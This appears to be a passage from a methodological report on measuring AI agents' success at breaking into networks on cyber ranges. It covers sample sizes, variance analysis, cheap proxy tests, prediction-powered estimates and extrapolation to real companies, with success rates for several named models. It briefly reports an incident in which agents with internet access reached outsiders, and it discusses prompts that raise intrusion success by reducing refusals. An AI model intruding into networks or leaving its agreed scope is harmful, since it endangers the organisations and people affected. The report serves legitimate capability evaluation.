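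Epoch AI points out that testing a leading model at full strength means using a product such as Claude Code as the harness, which makes results harder to reproduce. A developer can also update a hosted model or product between the two sites' tests. Starting the comparison with an open-weight model would be safer, because both sites can store it and run it unchanged.

Showing that two sites' success rates agree is expensive. If both sites have a true rate of 30%, each needs about 455 attempts for a 90% chance of showing that the rates agree within 10 percentage points. At AISI's figure of $85 for one long run, the 910 attempts would cost about $77,000. The replay and a comparison of how far the agents get are both much cheaper.

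Testers can compare single steps with physical machines in a laboratory, as SECURE did. Comparisons with real networks are harder. Breaking into a network without permission is a crime in the United States, Britain and many other countries. Even with permission, an agent could damage systems that people depend on or leave the agreed network, and AISI's incident in July 2026 showed that agents with internet access can reach outsiders. The companies that agree to such a test probably also have better security than those that refuse.

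Evaluators can make their ranges more like real networks by adding people who respond to alarms. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that relevant tests now probably need active defenders, though defenders make a test much more complex and expensive, and its result depends on their skill. Differences between teams of defenders add variance to the results, as differences between hosts did in the Sandia cluster. If an agent's success rate varies between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a test with two teams has a standard error of at least 10.6 points, even after thousands of attempts. Four teams would reduce that minimum to 7.5 points.

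### Ranking the inputs of an AI test

SECURE's polynomial method needs inputs that are measurable quantities, such as a token budget, a time limit or the number of machines. The success rate also has to change fairly smoothly with them. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, 53.9% and then 50.2% as the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to 50. A token budget may be harder to fit, because an agent that needs 20 million tokens to finish will always fail with 15 million. Ordinary polynomials can also predict success rates below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by modeling the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the success rate p.

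The model, the prompt and the harness have no natural order. An analyst could number four models from 1 to 4, but renumbering them would change the fitted curve. The main-effect index does not need a curve, however, only the average result for each category. Jiang and colleagues tested four models with three levels of information about the network, which is enough for an example:

| Model | Entry address and goal | Plus network layout | Plus services, known flaws and credentials |
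|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

When every cell is weighted equally, the level of information accounts for 75% of the variance among these rates, the choice of model for 20%, and the interaction between the two for 5%. As in SECURE's ranking, the result depends on the range of inputs the researchers chose. Leaving out the last column raises the share for choice of model to 85% and lowers the share for information to 14%.

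These shares also describe average success rates, not single attempts. The 12 combinations explain about 14% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds. The rest comes from differences between the ranges and from chance.

This calculation is a simple analysis of variance. A random-effects version is more suitable when the categories are a sample from many possible ones, such as a few of the prompts an attacker might write. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses one to separate differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise, with at least three completed runs of each configuration. It warns against pooling raw scores from several tasks, because differences in task difficulty would then look like differences between configurations. It also found that a run can finish without the agent making a real attempt. An intrusion test could likewise report how often the agent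 seriously tried and how often it succeeded when it did. These two rates would help distinguish a new prompt that raises the overall success rate by reducing refusals from one that makes the agent better at breaking in.

### Cheap tests and the limit on correlation

The multifidelity estimate is much harder to carry over. SECURE had fast formulas that tracked its emulation closely, but nobody has a formula for what an AI agent will do. An evaluator could use a shorter task or a smaller range as the low-fidelity test, but a yes-or-no outcome limits how strongly its results can correlate with those of the full test.

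Suppose that an agent completes the full attack in 10% of cases and passes the cheap test in 50%. Let p be the smaller rate and q the larger. The covariance of the two outcomes is the chance that both succeed minus pq. Both can't succeed more often than the rarer one does, so the covariance is at most p − pq. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

ρ ≤ (p − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) = √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

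Here ρ is 0.05/(0.3 × 0.5), or 0.33. Using the cheap test can remove at most ρ², or 11%, of the variance, which makes the error bars only 6% narrower. This is the best case, in which the agent never completes the full attack without passing the cheap test. Even then, the cheap test is worth running only if it costs less than 3% as much as a full attempt.

| Success on full attack | Success on cheap test | Highest possible correlation | Largest cut in variance |
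|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.33 | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.67 | 44% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 18% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.80 | 64% |

A good cheap test therefore has to be almost as hard as the full attack, which usually makes it expensive.

Partial scores raise this limit. If the cheap test gives a score spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail, its highest possible correlation with the outcome of a full attack that succeeds 10% of the time rises from 0.33 to 0.52, and the largest possible reduction in variance rises to 27%. The evaluator can also give the full attack a partial score, such as the share of stages completed, but this no longer measures the success rate, which is what a defender mostly cares about. Kimi K3 completed 64.6% of the stages on average but only 55.7% of the attacks.

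Chance lowers the correlation further. Two separate runs share nothing but the range, so their outcomes can correlate only because some ranges are harder than others. If all the attempts use one fixed range, the correlation is zero. In the earlier example with five variants, differences between variants account for 0.04 of a single attempt's total variance of 0.21, so even a perfect predictor of each variant's difficulty could remove only 19% of that variance. Averaging ten attempts per variant raises the share to 70%. A perfect predictor, applied to a large number of variants, would then reduce the standard error from 10.7 points to 5.8.

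Using the early part of the same run is more promising. Kimi K3 reached its first objective in 73.8% of attempts and could not finish without doing so, so reaching the objective and finishing have a correlation of 0.67, even though both are yes-or-no outcomes. An evaluator could let some attempts run to the end and stop many others after the first objective. This also works on a single range, but it saves resources only if a shortened attempt uses less than about 15% of what a full one does, and the first stage of a three-stage attack will often use more than that.

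*EarlyEval* (2026) stops each run as soon as its outcome seems clear. It trains one program to predict success and another to predict failure, using complete runs by other agents on the same tasks. The shortened runs ranked 16 agents in the same order as full runs, except that three agents moved by one place. Success rates can still be biased when the ranking is good, for instance if the programs predict failure too early for an agent that works slowly.

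### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference deals with this kind of bias. The evaluator has a program predict the result for every case, obtains real results for a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the predictions:

estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (result − prediction) for the sample

For example, suppose a program predicts an average success rate of 35% over 500 ranges. The agent attacks 40 of them, chosen at random, and succeeds in 12, or 30%. The program had predicted 38% for those 40, which was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 35 − 8, or 27%. This is SECURE's control variate with the weight fixed at −1, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions do make it less precise, sometimes more so than using the 40 attempts alone, and a weight closer to zero reduces that risk.

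*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found that prediction-powered estimates from a random sample beat plain random sampling on every dataset it tested. Choosing test cases by how much they would reduce the variance worked better still. Using the predictions without correction gave biased results. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) applies the same correction to choosing the best of several options, and the amount of variance it can remove has the same limit as in SECURE's estimate.

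These methods suit a large collection of ranges better than the few that AISI has. They require many cases where predicting the result takes far fewer resources than an actual attempt, and automatically built ranges would provide them. The predictor could use a range's size, the kinds of vulnerability in it and the results of older models. But it would not remove the noise in single attempts. If differences between ranges make up 19% of the variance, a perfect predictor of those differences narrows the error bars by only 10%.

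Other methods drop the correction and rely on the prediction alone. *PACE* (2026) predicts how well a model will do on agent tasks from its answers to selected ordinary test questions, at about a hundredth of the cost. Across 14 models and four sets of tasks, its predictions were off by 3.8 points on average. *PACE* cautions that the error may grow for models unlike those it was calibrated on. These could include new frontier models, which evaluators most want to test.

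*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found a similar weakness in small subsets of tasks. When the harness changed, the subsets still ranked agents well, but the share of score variance they predicted fell from 90% to 65%. A reduced test may therefore be enough to tell which of two models is more capable, but estimating a success rate requires at least some full attempts.

### When an agent remembers

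SECURE's Markov chain fits AI agents poorly because it doesn't account for earlier attempts. Agents keep notes, retry failed steps or look for other routes, and they can get stuck. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), agents repeated more actions in the runs they lost. An agent that has tried the same thing five times at one step probably has a worse chance of advancing than one that has just reached that step.

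Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 50% chance of passing a step in its first hour on it and a 10% chance in each later hour. An evaluator who watches many attempts for up to five hours each, and assumes a Markov chain, would fit a single hourly chance of 24.7%.

| Time allowed | True chance of passing | Chance according to the Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 25% |
| 5 hours | 67% | 76% |
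| 10 hours | 81% | 94% |

The chain understates the agent's early speed and overstates its later persistence. The last row would mislead anyone who used short tests to predict what the agent could do with a larger budget.

Multi-state models, which medical statisticians use to follow patients through the stages of a disease, are more flexible because the chance of moving between states can depend on how long the agent has been in its current state, how often it has failed there and which route it took. An attempt that runs out of budget counts as unfinished, not as proof that the agent would never have passed.

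A model with five stages, three categories of earlier failures and two routes has 30 combinations to estimate, and ten attempts would leave most of them without data. Jiang and colleagues' collection of runs is large enough to try fitting such a model. It includes 4,393 attempts by Kimi K3 without a guide, and records when the agent first reached each objective. The fitted model would describe only that agent, with at most an hour per attempt.

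If an evaluator only wants the chance of completing the whole attack, it is simpler to measure every stage within the same attempts. Kimi K3 reached the first objective in 73.8% of attempts. Of those attempts, 87.0% reached the second, and 86.8% of those reached the third. Multiplying these rates gives the observed success rate, 55.7%, without assuming that the stages are independent. The stage rates also show where attempts fail.

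Testing stages separately and multiplying their success rates again assumes that the stages are independent, which is doubtful for AI agents. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests built around complete attack scenarios, is based on the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to order tasks, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. Multiplying the success rates for single tasks would overstate the chance of completing the attack. A separate test of a late stage is still useful if agents rarely get that far, as with the industrial part of Cooling Tower, but it measures how a fresh agent performs from a clean starting position.

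### From a range to real networks

Running more attempts on a cyber range gives a more precise estimate of the success rate on that range. The success rate on real networks is a different quantity, and it is undefined until someone specifies which networks. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Its average success rate is 35% if the easier task makes up a quarter of the population, and 65% if it makes up three quarters.

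A usable definition might be all British companies with 50 to 250 employees that run their own Windows network, on a given date, attacked by an agent that starts with one employee's password and has a budget of $500. The evaluator could then divide the population into types, build ranges for each type and weight the results by how common the types are. The numbers here are invented:

| Type of network | Share of companies | Success rate on matching ranges |
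|---|---|---|
| Undivided, no monitoring | 60% | 60% |
| Divided into segments | 30% | 30% |
| Segmented, with staff who respond to alarms | 10% | 5% |

The weighted rate is 45.5%, compared with 32% for a plain average of the three rates. The estimate will be wrong if the shares are wrong, perhaps because companies overstate their security in surveys. Weighting also corrects only for the features that define the types, so if every range is easier than the networks it represents, the result will be too high with any set of weights.

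Building a thousand ranges automatically doesn't provide such a population. Jiang and colleagues kept a candidate only if a guided agent could complete the attack, which left 1,148 of 1,840. This is reasonable for a test of ability, since failing at an impossible task reveals nothing, but a real network may have no route that an attacker could complete. If the rejected candidates were all impossible and counted as failures, Kimi K3's success rate would fall from 56% to 35%. However, a second model completed 12 of the 150 rejected candidates that the researchers rechecked, so some were possible. The candidates also weren't a sample of real companies' networks, because each was built with a known vulnerability in every layer.

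Tests on unfamiliar ranges help only to the extent that those ranges differ in the ways real networks do. One agent in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms* won 52.2% of its runs on a network layout it had seen and 51.6% of 250 runs on a new one. The similar rates are good evidence that the agent had not simply memorized the layout, but weak evidence about companies with other software, real users and defenders, because none of those changed between the two layouts.

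A population average also assumes that attackers pick companies at random. In the invented table, an attacker who can recognize undivided networks from outside and targets them succeeds 60% of the time rather than 45.5%. Anyone estimating expected harm nationally therefore needs to state how attackers pick their targets as well as which companies exist.
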